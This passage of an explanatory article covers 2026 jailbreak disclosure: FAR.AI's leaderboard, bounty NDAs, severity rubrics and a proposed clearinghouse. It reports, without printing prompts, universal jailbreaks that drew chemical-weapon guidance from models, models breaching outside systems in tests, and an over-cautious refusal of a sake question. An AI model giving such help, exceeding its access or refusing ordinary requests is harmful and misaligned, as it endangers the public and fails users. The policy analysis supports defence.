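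The redactions make a short interval easier to defend, because publication didn't give readers a working attack. FAR.AI also argued that other companies already used defences against every class of attack in the report. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that retraining a main model is slow and expensive, but that a developer can cheaply retrain the separate filters around it. Two weeks might therefore be enough to block the combinations FAR.AI had found. Neither two weeks nor three months would be enough to build strong safeguards from scratch, which in Gleave's experience takes about a year of testing and revision.

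#### Replies and later changes

Rohin Shah, director of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini’s safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google was constantly improving its safeguards. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman attributed his company's result to its "sustained investment" in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to the magazine.

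Shah's objection is partly fair, since the team did not measure how useful the answers were, and developers disagree about how to grade severity. But FAR.AI chose domains where companies themselves say misuse could be most dangerous, and it counted only attacks that worked on most requests in a domain. The report shows that Gemini lacked protection against attacks that two competitors had stopped, though it isn't a full assessment of Gemini.

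Neither Google nor SpaceXAI announced a specific fix in their replies to WIRED, and FAR.AI's report and launch post do not mention one. A better score in a later test would not prove that FAR.AI's report had caused a fix, as the two Grok models show. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI tested two weeks later. The tests were so close together that SpaceXAI probably made this improvement without seeing the first results.

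Google has since released newer models. In November 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, gave Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7% chance of failing against a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical weapons figure was 1.4%. Gray Swan's attacks and measure differ from FAR.AI's, so these figures cannot show whether Google closed the gaps FAR.AI reported in July.

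## The dispute over how jailbreaks should be reported, 2026

On 3 August 2026, five days after FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper published a critique of how AI companies handle reports of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and has found universal jailbreaks himself. He and Gleave complain that many developers have no official channel for these reports, and that the few existing channels usually require an NDA with no end date. They also object that developers grade the severity of each jailbreak themselves, often by criteria that outsiders can't see.

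Both have run into these problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, at the company's address for reporting problems with its models. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Developers are more receptive to FAR.AI because it tests models for several of them and knows staff at others. Even so, companies dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution, without naming the companies, that one developer responded to a report of a universal jailbreak by saying it was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as "P0", its most urgent category.

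### What the reporting programmes allow

By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic ran three programmes that accepted jailbreaks under set terms.

| Programme | Scope | Who can report | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | NDA |
| Anthropic's private bounty | New jailbreaks that draw out harmful biological answers | Invited or accepted researchers | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
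| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March but excluded jailbreaks, and pointed researchers to occasional private campaigns on particular harms. In July OpenAI (2026) made its biology campaign an ongoing programme and doubled the reward. This partly addresses one of the complaints in the August article, that bounties open for only a month or two, though the programme still covers only biology. Participants must sign an NDA, which in the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported a much higher maximum reward for exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's bug bounty that November.

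Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a CBRN jailbreak. That slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks, but the same policy lists an email address for reporting them, and Anthropic gives Claude users another. These addresses come with few assurances. Anthropic promises bounty hunters that it will acknowledge a report within three business days and won't take legal action against anyone who follows the rules, but it is unclear whether either promise covers jailbreaks, which the policy puts out of scope.

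Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for other flaws, such as an assistant that leaks a user's private emails. For harmful answers, Google relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produced no acknowledgement, and a legal form for explaining why the content was unlawful in the user's country. Neither had a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, so Google would see one bad answer without the technique that could produce thousands.

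### Why the bounties require silence

OpenAI did not explain the NDA in its July announcement. Anthropic had an ordinary reason for confidentiality in 2025, when it asked researchers to attack filters it had not yet deployed (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave also accept the general reason for secrecy, the danger of publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it.

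That reason is weaker once a fix exists, yet Anthropic forbids participants in its private bounty from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. When Anthropic finds flaws in other companies' software, by contrast, it aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

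Withholding a jailbreak prompt after a fix is still defensible, because the prompt may work on a competitor's model or on the same company's next release. But this doesn't justify hiding that the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. It would also let them tell governments and any other company whose models have the same flaw. Current NDAs are unclear about warning other companies, so a researcher who reports to one may not know whether it is legal to warn another.

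Both companies have accepted looser terms elsewhere. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors keep editorial control of their reports and that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to roughly this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors who can publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay. These assessors see far more confidential material than a bounty hunter does. If Anthropic can let assessors publish criticism of its internal systems, it could probably let a bounty hunter publish a short description of a jailbreak it has already fixed.

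Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a more open arrangement is possible for jailbreaks too. Anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after coordinating the timing, and report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic set it up after the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic treats cyber reports so differently from CBRN ones. The programme doesn't pay for reports, though Anthropic has warned that without well-paid channels a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

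### Who decides how severe a jailbreak is

Along with the cyber programme, Anthropic published a draft severity rubric that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
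- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the grade is 0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum grade, which graders can raise but not lower.

The first question makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This could complicate grading when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, since graders assessing one model would have to decide whether another jailbroken model counts as a tool that attackers already have.

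Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because a successful universal jailbreak embarrasses them. That is plausible, but independent people also disagree about severity. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the White House's report on the Fable jailbreak at Anthropic's request, without payment. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said Fable had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had complied when the testers asked it to fix the code. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended", while the government thought it serious enough to cut off a product.

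A published rubric would have shown which score the two sides disagreed about, though it would not have settled that argument. Anthropic's draft covers only cyber jailbreaks. For other domains, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and the developer would include those decisions in its public statistics.

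### Whether developers can fix jailbreaks quickly

Google excludes jailbreaks because they are slow to fix. OpenAI has given a similar reason for excluding harmful content from its public bounty, calling the problem "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. That seems to conflict with Gleave's view in 2024 that the fine-tuning flaw in GPT-4 might take years to solve.

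Gleave's two positions differ mainly because they concern different types of flaw. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak prompt leaves the model and its filters unchanged, so the developer can retrain a filter to catch it. Gleave has not said that fine-tuning attacks have become easy to stop. The remedies he favoured in 2026 for models whose weights anyone can download included removing dangerous material from the data before the main training run, which no developer can do in a few weeks.

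Defences against jailbreak prompts have also improved. Davies reported in December 2025 that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although his team still broke every model it tested.

Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he had spent much of a decade arguing that attackers would keep the advantage, but now thought defenders could win on one specific problem, stopping a chatbot from giving detailed help with a harmful project over a long conversation. The attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without triggering any monitor, and a jailbroken model tends to mention the harmful purpose in its written reasoning.

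Gleave is less optimistic about dual-use requests. A developer can block biology questions broadly because few customers ask them. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. The same approach would be expensive in cybersecurity, because the code for a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's control of a computer, looks much like the code for an ordinary driver. A filter that blocks rootkit code will also block some driver code, and programmers are among the AI companies' most valuable customers.

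A reporting channel can be useful even if developers can block only some jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic accepts in its rubric that some jailbreaks exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch", and it runs an open channel anyway. The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a fair reason not to promise a deadline for every report, but it doesn't justify refusing all reports, because a developer has to see a jailbreak to know whether it can block it quickly.

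### How the proposed clearinghouse would work

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, that would take reports all year. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets models from three companies, A, B and C, to give detailed help with chemical weapons. The dates below are invented because the article calls only for a limited embargo with reasonable time for a fix.

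1. **Intake.** The researcher proves her identity, signs an NDA covering the prompt and the harmful answers, and submits one report.
2. **Grading.** Chemical weapons specialists check whether the answers are accurate. The clearinghouse then grades the jailbreak against a rubric that all the leading developers helped to write, and rates it as severe.
3. **Notice.** It tells A, B, C and the relevant government bodies on the same day, and starts a 45-day embargo.
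4. **Fix.** A blocks the jailbreak on day 5 and shares its training examples through a dataset that the clearinghouse hosts securely. B uses them to retrain its own filter by day 20. C has no fix by day 45.
5. **Publication.** The researcher describes the jailbreak in general terms, gets public credit, and receives a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearinghouse publishes how long each company took.

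Part of the first step already exists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* announced a working demo of FLARE-AI, the form that can send one report to several recipients. FLARE-AI does not provide the grading, the shared datasets or the bounty fund.

If the researcher publishes on day 45, attackers learn that Company C's model is still vulnerable. Leaving out the prompt reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If the clearinghouse instead extends the embargo, the slowest company controls when everyone else can speak publicly.

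People also disagree about how much detail is safe. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, set out its own rules in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight open-weight models an overall grade but combined the models' results on indiscriminate weapons, and they expect to keep doing so. Under that rule, the clearinghouse could not tell the public which of the three companies had failed on chemical weapons. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives these results for each model. MLCommons' stricter rule makes more sense for open-weight models, since developers cannot patch downloaded copies.

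Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say who would check that A and B had blocked the whole class of attack and not just the reported prompt. Maple and colleagues suggest one way to check, which is to tell developers about the general failure but keep the test prompts secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass the test without making it safer. A clearinghouse could similarly hold back a few variants of the jailbreak and try them after each company reported a fix. The companies would have less material for retraining, but the published repair times would be better evidence of how long it took to block the whole class of attack.

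### Leaks, liability and companies that stay out

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, which would make it a target for spies and criminals. Notifying all the companies at the same time adds to the danger, because a leak from A on day 6 would expose B and C before either had a fix. The clearinghouse could limit that risk by sending the prompt only to companies whose models the prompt works on. Gleave has said companies might face export problems if they shared CBRN safety data abroad, and a clearinghouse might face the same problems if C were a Chinese company.

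Companies that learn of a problem at the same time may still disclose it at different times. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July 2026 that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered it a single issue, but the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. The breaches were not jailbreaks, but the case shows why a clearinghouse would need the companies to agree on a publication date in advance.

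Liability could discourage companies from joining a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks might later help prove negligence. A clearinghouse would create such a record, with a date and a severity grade. However, a company that stays out would still face this risk if the clearinghouse notified it anyway, since a plaintiff could point to a warning it had ignored. The effect on participation probably depends on how courts treat companies that receive a report and act on it promptly.

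The clearinghouse might also not be independent, because the developers would help write its rubric and pay for its bounties. In June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) proposed that US government bodies receive jailbreaks, reproduce them, assess their severity and authorise publication. That would reduce the developers' influence, but the final decision would rest with a government that had already disagreed with Moussouris about Fable. Researchers would also lose the freedom to publish that CERT/CC gives them.

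FAR.AI has an interest in the outcome too. It tests models for developers and governments, and a clearinghouse would need people with its skills to reproduce and grade jailbreaks. FAR.AI would also benefit from outside grading because companies now dispute its assessments. These interests are a reason to have someone else grade FAR.AI's reports, but they don't make the proposal wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to overlapping proposals from CNAS and from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers.

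The plan does not require companies to take part, and developers distrust one another enough to resist much smaller steps. Participants at a recent FAR.AI workshop resisted a proposal that developers notify one another before training models that reason in a form people cannot read, because they feared giving away trade secrets. Gleave took this as evidence that the industry needs a third party to coordinate it. A third party could keep one company's secrets from another, but it could not make a company respond to its messages.
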